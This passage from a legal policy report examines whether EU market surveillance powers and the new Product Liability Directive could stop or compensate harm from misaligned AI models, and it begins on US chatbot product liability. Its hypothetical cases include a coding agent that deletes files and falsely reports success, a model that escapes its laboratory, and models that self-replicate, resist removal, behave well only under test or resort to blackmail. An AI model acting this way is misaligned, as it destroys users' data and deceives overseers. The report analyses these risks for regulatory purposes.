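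## What can market surveillance authorities do to a frontier model?

National market surveillance authorities enforce both the GPSR and the CRA, although a country may assign the two laws to different offices. Most of their work concerns goods such as toys, cosmetics and electrical appliances. The Market Surveillance Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, gives them a common set of powers, and the CRA adds a procedure for products that pose a cybersecurity risk.

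Market surveillance authorities cannot use the CRA procedure yet. The CRA's chapters on enforcement and fines apply only from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws and severe incidents since September 2026. In the 15 months between those dates, a manufacturer that does not report an attack breaks the CRA but faces no fine under it.

A hypothetical case shows how the procedure would work. A laboratory sells an installed coding agent built on its own model, and in spring 2028 customers in several countries find that the agent behaves as in case B.

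### How an authority finds out

Because there was no attacker, the laboratory probably does not have to report the deletions, so the authority depends on other people to report them. The authority must tell consumers where to send complaints and how to report incidents, and must cooperate with researchers and consumer organisations where relevant. A researcher who can reproduce the deletions would help most, since deceived customers may not complain.

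Authorities must also conduct "sweeps", in which several countries check the same kind of product at the same time. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, can propose sweeps based partly on manufacturers' reports. Misbehaviour that nobody has to report is therefore less likely to prompt one. During a sweep, inspectors may buy products under a cover identity. This is useful for checking AI agents, because a company could easily show officials a more cautious version of the agent than the one its customers use.

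The authority must evaluate the agent once it has "sufficient reason to consider" that the agent presents a significant cybersecurity risk, even without proof. According to the definition reproduced on cyberresilienceact.eu, this is a risk whose technical characteristics suggest a high likelihood of an incident that could have a severe impact, such as considerable material or non-material loss.

The definition does not specify whether to measure the likelihood per customer or across all customers. Deletions that are rare for each customer may still happen every day across all customers. Counting across all customers seems right, because the authority evaluates the product, not one customer's copy.

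Even so, the threshold is poorly suited to the most serious risks. Suppose a laboratory test suggests that a model might, in rare circumstances, copy itself to other computers and resist attempts to remove it. The harm could be enormous, but the test would not show that it was highly likely, so the authority might have to wait for more evidence before using this procedure.

### What it can demand

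Article 53 of the CRA gives the authority access, on a reasoned request, to the data it needs to assess the product's design, development, production and vulnerability handling. This includes the manufacturer's internal documents. For the coding agent, the authority could ask for the results of tests before release, records of earlier deletions and the laboratory's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

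Article 14 of the Market Surveillance Regulation also lets authorities demand technical specifications and access to embedded software, enter business premises, and inspect without notice. They can also buy samples and reverse-engineer them. These powers are harder to use against a laboratory outside the EU, because national inspectors cannot enter its premises there.

The authority could probably also demand the model's weights if it needed them for the assessment. The CRA requires officials to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code, but does not give the manufacturer a general right to withhold it. An authority that could not run the model would have little use for the weights. It would learn more from a test account with complete logs and without the laboratory's usual filters. Article 53 covers data and documentation, so a laboratory could dispute whether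 it must provide such an account.

The authority can demand much less if a start-up sells the agent and pays a laboratory for access to the model. It can demand the start-up's documents, but the laboratory has no obligations to the authority under Article 53 because it is not the agent's manufacturer. Nannini and colleagues point out that the AI Act also regulates an agent and its underlying model separately, and that different companies may be responsible for each. Under that Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the model.

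The responsible authority can also depend on what the agent does. If the agent is a high-risk system under the AI Act, such as one that screens job applicants, the authorities designated under that Act also enforce the CRA for it. Two agents built on the same model could therefore have different supervisors in the same country.

### From a corrective order to an EU-wide ban

If the evaluation shows that the agent changes customers' data without their authorisation and so fails the CRA's essential requirements, the authority must require the laboratory to bring the agent into compliance, withdraw it or recall it. The laboratory must do this for every affected product it has supplied in the EU, not only in the country that investigated.

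| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the product | National authority | Without undue delay |
| Hear the manufacturer | National authority | Normally at least ten working days, unless the matter is urgent |
| Correct, withdraw or recall the product | Manufacturer | A reasonable period that the authority sets |
| Restrict or ban it provisionally | National authority | After that period, if the correction is inadequate |
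| Object to the national measure | Other member states or the Commission | Three months from notification |
| Decide whether a disputed measure is justified | Commission | Nine months from notification |

If nobody objects within three months, the national measure counts as justified, and all the other member states must restrict the agent as well. A single authority can therefore get an agent off the whole EU market. If another state objects, the Commission consults both sides and decides whether every state must ensure the agent's withdrawal or the first state must lift its measure.

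The product changes often, so the laboratory may replace its model during the nine-month dispute. It may then argue that the new version, if it is a substantial modification, is a new product that the ban does not cover. The authority could try to prevent this by defining the banned product by its fault, for example as any version of the agent that can delete files without keeping a copy. It would still need some evidence that each new version had the fault.

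The Commission can also intervene itself under Article 56, but only when circumstances justify immediate intervention "to preserve the proper functioning of the internal market", it has sufficient reason to think that the product still violates the CRA, and national authorities have taken no effective measures. It must then evaluate the product, with ENISA's help if it wants, and consult the member states and the company before it can order a withdrawal or recall across the EU.

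This procedure is slower than the word "immediate" suggests, because a committee of member-state representatives has to vote on the order. The CRA does not use the EU's special procedure for urgent measures, which allows a measure to be adopted before the committee is consulted. The delay may be tolerable for an insecure camera, but if an agent were spreading damage every hour, national authorities would have to act first, and the Commission's power would matter mainly if they failed to.

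### What a breach can cost

Article 64 sets three levels of maximum fine. In each, the limit for a company is the higher of a fixed sum and a share of its worldwide annual turnover:

- €15 million or 2.5% for breaking the essential requirements or the manufacturer's main duties, including reporting;
- €10 million or 2% for breaking various other duties, including the duty to give authorities access to data;
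- €5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request.

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €500 million for an insecure agent. Authorities must consider the gravity and duration of the breach and the size of the company, and they can combine a fine with a ban. But the two lower levels of fines create a strange incentive, because a company that refuses to hand over its test results risks twice the fine of one that hands over a misleading selection. With frontier models, the authority may have no independent way to notice what is missing.

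### Article 57 and the product that complies

Article 57 deals with a product that meets the CRA's requirements and is dangerous anyway. The authority must first evaluate it under Article 54. If it finds that the product complies but presents a significant cybersecurity risk, it must act if the product also presents a risk to any of the following:

- people's health or safety;
- compliance with laws that protect fundamental rights;
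- the services of essential entities under NIS2, such as large hospitals or power companies;
- "other aspects of public interest protection".

The authority can order the manufacturer to remove the risks, or to withdraw or recall the product. The manufacturer must correct every affected product throughout the EU. Unlike a ban under Article 54, an Article 57 measure does not automatically bind the other member states after three months. The Commission has no fixed deadline for evaluating the measure, and it can impose its own measures in exceptional circumstances.

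This looks like a promising tool against misalignment. An authority doesn't have to show that the laboratory broke a rule or that its model has a "vulnerability", the term that caused so much trouble in case B, and it doesn't have to wait for a technical standard on AI agents. The last item on the list is broad enough to include public security, fair elections and perhaps society's ability to keep control of AI systems. An authority could order narrower permissions or a reliable stop button without explaining why the model misbehaves.

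Article 57 could be especially useful in the early years of the CRA, because the first harmonised standards will not cover unexpected behaviour by a model. If an agent met all of those standards and still wiped hospitals' records, Article 57 would let an authority act without first having to show that the standards were inadequate.

But Article 57 requires both kinds of risk. A risk to the public interest is not enough unless there is also a significant cybersecurity risk, which requires likely harm to data or services. Political manipulation by a chatbot, or a model's sabotage of its successor's safety tests, may harm neither. Article 57 would then not cover them, although they are among the kinds of misalignment for which a catch-all provision would be most useful.

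A bolder authority could try to get around this because Article 57 does not state that the second risk must result from the first. Many agents may remain susceptible to planted instructions, so an authority could use that weakness to satisfy the first condition and then order changes to address manipulation, an unrelated risk. The plural in "the relevant risks" gives this reading some support. A court would probably reject it, though, because lawmakers meant the CRA to target cybersecurity risks, and the reading would let authorities regulate any hackable product for almost any purpose.

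Article 57 also covers fewer cases than it seems to. Annex I already requires a level of security appropriate to the risks, and an agent with a significant cybersecurity risk will often fail that requirement. The authority would then use Article 54, which is easier to enforce across the EU. Another weakness is that Article 64, which covers fines, does not mention Article 57. A fine for ignoring an Article 57 order would have to rest on another duty, such as the manufacturer's duty to cooperate with authorities, or on national law.

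Article 57 is therefore best understood as a reserve power against AI systems that are likely to do what hackers do. It is useful, particularly against agents with access to important systems, but it cannot fill the gaps left by the CRA's definitions because it depends on them.

### What it means to recall a model

Under the Market Surveillance Regulation, withdrawal means stopping a product in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall means getting back a product that users already have. Lawmakers wrote these definitions for physical goods that can be returned. Applying them to software requires a looser interpretation, in which disabling or replacing the product counts as getting it back.

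A cloud model is the easiest to deal with because the laboratory can switch it off or go back to an earlier version, which changes every agent that depends on it at once. The limits are legal rather than technical, since the CRA covers the model only as part of the agent. The laboratory could obey the order and still offer the same model in a browser, where a separate authority would need its own legal ground to act.

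The laboratory behind an installed agent can stop new downloads, send an update that disables the program and refuse requests from old copies. It can also reach its users much more easily than a kettle maker can. According to European Commission slides, consumers often miss recall notices or ignore them. Under the GPSR, companies must contact consumers directly where possible and offer at least two of three remedies (repair, replacement and refund). An update could serve as the repair for an agent. A sudden shutdown can harm businesses that rely on the agent, so the authority may have to give them time to switch.

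Recall mostly fails for weights that people have already downloaded. The publisher can delete its own copy, and where there is a serious risk and no other effective remedy, authorities can order websites to remove the related content or have access to the sites restricted. But anyone who has downloaded a copy can still use it, retrain it or upload it under another name. An authority could act against companies that sell products containing the weights, since each is the manufacturer of its own product. If the publisher is only an open-source steward, the authority can require it to correct breaches of its lighter duties but cannot fine it.

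All these remedies depend on the developer still controlling the model. If a misaligned model had copied its weights to computers the developer doesn't control, the developer would be in much the same position as a publisher of open weights, and a recall order would achieve very little.

### Staff, money and skill

The CRA requires member states to give their authorities adequate funding and technical resources, and staff with the necessary cybersecurity skills, but it sets no minimum. The duty to designate the authorities, like the rest of the enforcement chapter, applies only from December 2027. *Mapping the funding gaps in the market surveillance and customs enforcement* (D'Angelo, Casolari and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Parliament, examined the shortfalls at national authorities and identified "structural imbalances" in how governments finance them.

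Market surveillance authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, or roughly 46,000 across the EU. Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous non-food products, carried 4,671 alerts in 2025, which Ashton notes was 13% more than the year before and more than double the number in 2022. Cosmetics accounted for 36% of them, followed by toys and electrical goods. An inspector can have a laboratory identify the ingredients in a face cream, but there is no comparably routine test for whether an AI agent will delete files that get in its way.

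Parcels from abroad take up much of the authorities' attention. Ashton reports that 5.8 billion low-value consignments entered the EU in 2025, while customs checks fell from 203 per million imports in 2022 to 82 in 2024. When authorities inspected toys and small electronics from four large marketplaces in 2025, 55% broke the rules, and laboratory tests found 84% of the products dangerous. *EU customs controls fail to keep pace with e-commerce surge, report shows* (Pandiello, 2026) also cites Commission figures that show wide differences between national authorities.

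Those differences may matter less for AI than for toys. A toy importer can look for the port with the fewest checks, but a coding agent is usually on sale everywhere, so any one capable authority can start a case. But that authority would bear most of the cost of an investigation that also benefits the other 26 countries, so each country has a reason to wait for another to go first.

Checks can change companies' behaviour quickly when the duty is simple. The Brussels Times reports that 91% of online marketplaces had registered with Safety Gate and named a contact point for authorities, up from 53% a year earlier. Even then, 42% of the product listings lacked required information. An authority can verify a registration in a minute, whereas assessing an agent requires weeks of testing by people who understand both security and machine learning. ENISA and the national incident response teams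 can provide technical analysis, but they specialise in attacks, so they would help more in case A than in case B.

### The planned European Product Act

The Commission planned to revise these rules in 2026 through the European Product Act. A group of member states asked for one act combining the New Legislative Framework with the Market Surveillance Regulation, and for a separate revision of the rules on standards, in a note the Council of the EU (2026) circulated before a ministers' meeting in May. In September, *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels* (Kroet, 2026) described a draft and gave 6 October as the planned release date. Any proposal then needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

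The draft dealt mainly with cheap imports. It would charge a fee on products entering the EU and give customs officers new digital tools for spotting illegal ones. Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) reports that the draft would also make online marketplaces liable and centralise enforcement. A fee on parcels may not cover downloaded software, but the money could free up staff for other work.

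Centralised enforcement could make a bigger difference to AI. France called for an EU market surveillance authority in December 2025, and industry groups support the idea as long as the new body does not take over all the national authorities' work. Few countries could justify hiring a team to test frontier agents, but one EU body could do it for all of them. It could also check products sold to businesses, which include many coding agents. According to Ashton, the technology industry association Orgalim wants this because national authorities concentrate on consumer goods.

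Orgalim's *Position paper on the European Product Act market surveillance* also calls for minimum criteria for checks and a new definition of a "product presenting a risk". The association wants the definition to include economic harm from non-compliant products, mainly to protect European manufacturers from unfair competition. Depending on its wording, the new definition might also help authorities act when an AI agent destroys a company's files without endangering anyone's health. It would not cover manipulation or loss of control unless lawmakers added those harms.

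The Commission scheduled its evaluation of the current Market Surveillance Regulation for the end of 2026, after the planned date of the proposal to replace it. Lawmakers may therefore have to decide how to reform enforcement before they fully know why it falls short. Nothing in the published outlines of the draft suggests that AI agents were among the reasons for the reform.

### The test cases

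From December 2027, case A would be a fairly ordinary investigation for an authority. The authority would learn of the theft from the seller's report, and could demand the seller's risk assessment to check whether the seller had considered planted instructions. It could order the seller to narrow access to stored passwords, and fine the seller if it had ignored the danger.

In case B, the authority has the same powers, but it would probably never learn of a single customer's lost files, or the loss would not amount to a significant cybersecurity risk if it did. It could act if many customers had the same experience and somebody connected their complaints. Neither a corrective order nor a fine would compensate the customer.

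In case C, there is no product to inspect, withdraw or recall, so neither the CRA procedure nor Article 57 applies. But Article 53 covers a product's development as well as its design. If the laboratory later sold an agent built on the same model, an authority could ask for any records of the escape it needed to judge whether the agent was secure enough to sell.

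## Would the EU's new product liability rules compensate harm from a misaligned model?

Market surveillance authorities can take a dangerous agent off the market, but they cannot make its manufacturer pay for the damage, which courts can do under the PLD. Liability is strict, so the claimant must prove the damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

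Strict liability suits misalignment better than a negligence rule does. A developer may run every test its competitors run and still release a model that deletes whatever obstructs its task. Under a negligence rule, the developer could argue that it took reasonable care. The court considers how safe the model was under the PLD, so reasonable care is not in itself a defence.

### Which software, and whom to sue

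*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lists software among the products it covers. Under Recital 13, this includes AI systems, whether people install the software or use it over a network. The directive therefore covers a chatbot used in a browser, which the Cyber Resilience Act normally excludes as a remote service.

A start-up that sells an agent under its own name is the agent's manufacturer, even if it rents the model. The laboratory that built the model is also liable, as the manufacturer of a component, if a defect in the model made the agent defective. The injured person can then claim the full amount from either company. This closes a gap in the CRA, which gives the laboratory no duties when a start-up rents its model.

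The laboratory has one defence of its own, which is to prove that the defect came from the design of the start-up's product or from the start-up's instructions. In case B, it could argue that its model was safe enough for writing code and that the start-up should not have let the model delete files without asking. The start-up would answer that the model was supposed to follow its user's wishes. The customer can sue both companies without having to settle this dispute.

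If the developer is outside the EU, the customer can also sue the model's importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. A cloud model may have no importer, so the customer might have to sue the foreign developer and enforce the judgment abroad.

### When the rules start

The PLD applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text and the European Parliament's summary give the date as 9 December, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the directive's date in May. Older products stay under the 1985 rules until someone substantially modifies them. A software update or an AI system's continued learning can be a substantial modification. Developers replace their models often, so few frontier models will stay under the old rules for long.

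Many member states are late in passing the national laws that implement the directive. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer 2026. Twelve other states had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since passed its act and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria's justice ministry had consulted on a draft, but by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament.

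In a state that misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. The court must apply the old national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. For a while, two people in different states with the same injury from the same AI agent may therefore have different rights.

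### When misbehaviour is a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. An agent that wipes a home computer may therefore be defective, but an agent is not defective merely because it writes clumsy code.

Under Article 7, the court must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. Under recital 32, manufacturers are responsible for harm from "unexpected behaviour" if their design made such behaviour possible. None of the other four EU laws comes as close to describing misalignment. The developer of a model with fixed parameters might reply that the recital concerns only products that learn after sale. But Article 7's list of circumstances is not exhaustive, and a user who loses files has the same reason to complain whether or not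 the model keeps learning.

It is harder to say how much safety people may expect from a technology that they know makes mistakes. The developer cannot settle this with a warning, because recital 31 rules out avoiding liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". A safer competing product does not prove a defect either. A court would have little basis for deciding whether an agent may delete something important once in 10,000 tasks or once in a million. It could more easily ask whether a simple precaution was missing. Keeping a copy of every deleted file costs very little, so an agent that deletes files without doing so looks defective however rarely it deletes something important.

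One judgment that a model is defective might help many other claimants. According to recital 30, a court should be able to treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. Copies of a model are more alike than physical products from the same production series. But this part of the recital concerns products with especially high risks, such as life-sustaining medical devices, so a court might not extend it to a coding agent.

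### Whether a harmful answer is only information

Unlike software that deletes a file, a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine only produces text. Under recital 13, information is not a product, and the examples given are the contents of e-books and media files. A developer could argue that its chatbot's answers are also information.

In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice decided a similar question under the old directive. A newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, because it was a service and not one of the newspaper's inherent characteristics.

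The comparison with a newspaper helps a chatbot's developer less than it seems to. Better advice would not change a newspaper as a physical object, but producing answers is a chatbot's whole function, and the developer's training determines what those answers are like. The claimant can therefore argue that the defective product is the program that produced the answer, and recital 13 accepts that software can cause damage "through its execution". This seems the better view when a chatbot composes a dangerous answer itself. The developer's argument is stronger when the chatbot accurately quotes a web page that is wrong.

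The distinction could determine whether the PLD covers subtler kinds of misalignment. A chatbot that gradually talks a user out of medical treatment causes harm only through words. If courts treated those words as information, the directive would cover only AI systems that cause harm by taking actions, which would exclude persuasion like this.

In case B, the agent deletes the files by executing commands, so the information exclusion does not bar a claim. The false report that nothing was lost is text, but it is also how the user learns the product's condition. A fuel gauge conveys information too, and few people would doubt that a car is defective if its gauge shows a full tank when the tank is empty.

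### What a consumer and a firm would recover

Only natural persons can claim under the PLD, and only for three types of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless they use it exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for professional purposes.

If one of these has occurred, the manufacturer must compensate all resulting material losses. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

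In the consumer version of case B, a retired teacher ended up in hospital after the agent deleted a diary with a record of heart medicine. Suppose the same agent also deleted part of a software company's project. The sums below are invented.

| Loss | Teacher | Covered by the PLD? | Software company | Covered by the PLD? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring the files | €900 | Yes | €40,000 | No |
| Hospital costs | €1,500 | Yes | None | – |
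| Pain and suffering | €2,000 | If national law allows | None | – |
| Sales lost through delay | None | – | €150,000 | No |
| A year's subscription | €240 | No | €12,000 | No |
| **Total recovered** | | **€2,400 to €4,400** | | **€0** |

The PLD gives the teacher no refund for the agent, because it excludes damage to the defective product itself, but contract law may provide one. Januschewsky notes that the new rules drop the €500 that claimants previously had to bear themselves when a product damaged property, which makes small claims easier. A health insurer that paid the hospital can take over that part of the teacher's claim.

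A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, so the developer might argue that the teacher should have had a backup. The agent's false report weakens that argument, because a person who has been told that nothing is missing has no reason to check.

The software company cannot recover anything under the PLD because it is not a natural person. It can still sue under its contract or national negligence law, but the seller's standard terms may limit what it can recover. A seller cannot limit its liability to the teacher under the PLD, even if the teacher agreed to such a limit during installation.

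The rules only partly cover self-employed people. A freelance photographer can claim for damage to a laptop used for both work and private life, but not for damage to files used for both. Recital 22 excludes data with any professional use, to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. Coding agents mostly handle work files, so this exclusion rules out compensation for much of the damage they are likely to do.

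### Proving what the agent did

A customer in case B at first knows only that a file is missing and that the agent reported success, while the developer may have complete logs of the session. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees the documents.

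The evidence could include the session logs, pre-release test results and earlier complaints about deleted files. The developer may have to organise the evidence in a new document, and the court can require the developer to present technical material in an understandable form. For a claim about a neural network, organised and understandable evidence is more useful than a copy of the parameters.

The directive then offers the claimant several presumptions. A court must presume that the product is defective if:

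- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to disclose;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

The second presumption links liability to the CRA. Once the CRA's design requirements apply, in December 2027, an agent that does not protect its user's data against unauthorised changes may break one of them. Recital 46 also mentions products that lack legally required logging, so a developer cannot safely avoid lawsuits by keeping no records.

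The teacher might also rely on obvious malfunction. The recital's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. An agent that deletes a medical record while repairing a diary program is perhaps a less clear case, because some repairs involve removing files.

If none of these presumptions applies, a claimant harmed by a technically complex product may still be helped by Article 10(4). The court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them and shows that they are likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and under it the claimant need not explain how the AI system works. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have drafted this rule in less demanding terms, which may make claims easier there, though it is unclear whether the directive allows this.

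The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. In case B, the developer might use its logs to show that the teacher had deleted the diary by hand the previous evening. The rules give the claimant a fair chance of finding out what happened, and someone without access to the model can't reasonably expect more than that.

### Could anybody have discovered the tendency?

The developer's most promising defence is the development risk defence in Article 11(1)(e). Under it, a developer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence seems well suited to misalignment, because a developer may truthfully say that its model passed every test and that nobody can yet tell from its parameters what it will do.

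But the developer's own knowledge is irrelevant. Recital 52 refers to "the most advanced level of objective knowledge accessible", so the developer must show that the best available methods would have missed the defect. If a university had published a test that would have revealed it, the defence fails even if nobody at the company had read the paper.

More testing is an adequate way to discover many tendencies. If an agent deletes something important in one task out of 10,000, about 30,000 realistic test tasks give a 95% chance of seeing it happen. A tendency of one in a million would require about three million. Testing on that scale may be expensive, but expense does not support the defence, which depends on what was scientifically possible to discover. The defence is stronger when tests cannot resemble real use closely enough. For example, if a model behaves well whenever it can tell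 that it is being tested, more tests of the same kind would reveal nothing, and a developer could plausibly argue that no known method would have found the problem.

The developer's own published evaluations will often undermine the defence. If a developer reports at release that its model occasionally took destructive actions to finish a task, it could hardly claim later that nobody could have discovered this. Research on other companies' models also counts, because it is part of the objective state of knowledge. Anthropic's blackmail experiment covered 16 models from several developers, so every developer can know that models sometimes choose harmful means without being told to.

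The developer would answer that knowing about such behaviour in general is different from being able to find a specific defect in a given model. This is fair, because any complex product might have an unknown fault, and the defence would be worthless if a general suspicion could defeat it. A court would probably ask whether existing tests could have revealed the type of behaviour that caused the harm. The exact file or wording of the task should not matter.

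A developer that publishes less about its testing gives claimants less material for making a claim plausible, which they must do before a court will order disclosure. Beyond that, secrecy gains the developer little, because the court can then order it to disclose its test results. Not testing also gains it little, because the legal standard is objective. Regulators could remove the advantage of publishing less by requiring developers to publish their results.

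The article refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or during the period" in which the manufacturer controlled it, so a better test invented six months after a model's release could matter. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which weakens any argument a developer might make that the earlier date is enough. A developer that can update its model still controls it, so the better reading is that the developer must keep up with research for as long as it offers the model.

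Not all member states allow this defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland excludes it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Article 18 also lets a state remove the defence for a specific category of product if this serves a public interest and is proportionate. A state could use this power for frontier AI, but no state in Reed Smith's survey has announced plans to do so.

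### Harm outside the directive

An agent that sends its user's savings to the wrong account causes pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss without injury, damaged property or destroyed data. The PLD does not cover such losses, though it would make a company that sells such an agent pay for harm to people. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of the bank JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent. The directive also does not allow claims for invasions of privacy or discrimination alone.

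Nobody can claim under the PLD before damage has occurred. If a researcher shows that a widely used agent is likely to wipe its users' computers, those users cannot use the PLD to make the developer fix it. They would have to persuade an authority to act. The right to compensation also expires, normally ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear.

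Free and open-source software is outside the directive if its developer supplies it without any commercial activity. A university that publishes an open-weight model under a fully open licence would therefore not be liable for what the model does. A company that builds the model into a paid product would be liable for defects in the whole product, including the model. But someone who downloads the model from the university and runs it at home would have nobody to sue under the directive if it destroyed their files.

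The rules may also cover models that a company only uses internally. A manufacturer is not liable if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. But putting a product into service includes first using it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if it was never sold, and the definition of a manufacturer covers a company that makes a product "for their own use". Recital 26 suggests that the drafters had lifts and machinery in mind, but read literally, these words also cover a laboratory in Paris that uses its own unreleased model to write its commercial software.

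The laboratory could argue that a test is not yet a use in the course of business. A Californian laboratory that runs its model only in California has a simpler argument, because it has not used the model in the EU. The directive therefore covers some internal deployment, unlike the CRA and the GPSR, but coverage depends on where and why the laboratory runs the model.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

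In 2022, the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have filled some of these gaps. It would have made ordinary negligence claims easier to prove when AI caused the harm, mainly through disclosure of evidence and a presumption of causation. It would not have made developers strictly liable. Companies as well as individuals could have claimed under it, for any kind of damage that national law recognises.

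The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In its work programme, it had given the narrower reason that it saw no prospect of agreement among lawmakers.

Interest in this question revived after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, said several members of the European Parliament were concerned that people and businesses lack full protection when AI companies' experiments go wrong. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, maintained that the AI Act was sufficient.

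The Parliament debated the issue on 22 October 2026. According to Stanciuc, the socialist member Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that the Commission defended its decision. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

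Reviving the 2022 text would help a company whose computers a model had entered, but the company would still have to show that the laboratory was at fault. Van Sparrentak's proposal fits case C more directly because it does not depend on a sale. Kokalari overlooks that the AI Act lets authorities fine a developer but does not compensate the victim.

### Can liability prevent a disaster?

The case for liability as a safety measure is that developers know far more about their models than lawmakers do. Developers who have to pay for the harm their models cause have a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent it, without lawmakers having to write the right test into a statute. In the United States, senators from both parties have used this argument to support civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable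 For Rogue Hacks*.

The argument works well for frequent, moderate harms. A developer that pays compensation for a thousand deleted photo collections will soon make its agent keep copies. The argument may also work indirectly for larger harms if they come from the same tendency. An agent that removes whatever blocks its task can delete a diary today and disable a hospital's safety system later, so correcting the first problem may also prevent the second.

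Liability works badly as an incentive to take precautions when the harm could exceed everything the developer owns. Suppose a developer has assets of €50 billion, and its model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing €1 trillion in damage. A precaution costing €100 million would halve that chance. This would reduce the expected damage to society by €500 million, well over the precaution's cost. But the developer can lose at most €50 billion, so the precaution would reduce its expected liability by only €25 million, and a company that considered only its legal liability would not buy it.

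The EU's new Product Liability Directive (PLD) bans caps on liability, whereas the 1985 directive let states limit a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect. Victims still cannot recover more than the company is able to pay, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. If the company becomes insolvent, states may use compensation schemes to pay victims, but the PLD does not require them to set any up. If people had permanently lost control of an AI system, there might be no working court to sue in.

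When the developer could afford to pay for the damage, the directive's exclusions limit compensation more than insolvency does. Suppose an escaped model spreads through business networks and causes €2 billion in losses, only €40 million of it from injuries and destroyed private data. The developer would face at most about €40 million in claims under the PLD. Companies would bear the remaining losses and have to seek compensation under national law.

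Compulsory insurance could make more money available for compensation. It would also give insurers a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. International conventions require operators of nuclear plants to carry insurance, and the PLD leaves nuclear accidents to those conventions. The PLD has no similar requirement for AI. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their existing policies cover lost data and psychological injury, and what they exclude. The Commission must report by December 2030 on the availability of product liability insurance.

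Insurers would have difficulty pricing the risk, however, because they usually rely on many past claims that are independent of each other. Disasters caused by AI have no such record, and if one model fails, it may fail for millions of customers on the same day. Insurers would probably cap their cover, which would leave the most extreme damage uninsured.

### The test cases

In case A, the theft of the passwords alone is not compensable damage, because recital 20 distinguishes data leaks from the destruction of data. If the attacker then uses the passwords to erase a consumer's private photographs, the consumer can claim for their loss. The seller cannot reduce its liability by blaming the attacker if the agent's weakness made the agent defective. A company whose passwords the attacker stole has no claim under the PLD.

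In case B, the PLD is the first of the five laws under which the customer could get compensation. It covers the agent's misbehaviour even without an attacker, and its rules on evidence help to deal with the agent's false report. But it provides no compensation to companies or to professionals with work files, who are the typical customers of a coding agent.

In case C, the organisations whose computers the model entered cannot claim because they are not natural persons. A private individual whose data the model destroyed on one of those computers could claim only if the laboratory had put the model into service in the EU. If the laboratory had run the model only outside the EU, the individual would have to rely on national negligence law and find out what had happened inside the laboratory without the PLD's presumptions.

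## How have United States courts applied product liability to AI?

American courts have had chatbot cases since 2024, while the EU's new directive does not yet apply to any product. Product liability in the United States is mostly state law that judges developed case by case, so they can extend it to a new technology without new legislation. So far they have mostly allowed particular lawsuits to continue, without deciding whether the chatbot was defective.

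### What makes a design defective

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's own design, like a cracked bottle. Chatbot lawsuits mostly concern bad design and missing warnings instead, because every user gets the same model.

State courts mainly use two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the design's dangers against its benefits. The claimant usually must identify a reasonable alternative design, a practical change that would have reduced the danger. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law published in 1998, includes this requirement.

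If a companion chatbot told a teenager to keep secrets from their parents, jurors applying the consumer expectations test would need little more than their own sense of what a family expects. Under the risk-utility test, the family's lawyers would need an expert to show, for example, that a filter would have caught such replies without making the chatbot much less useful.

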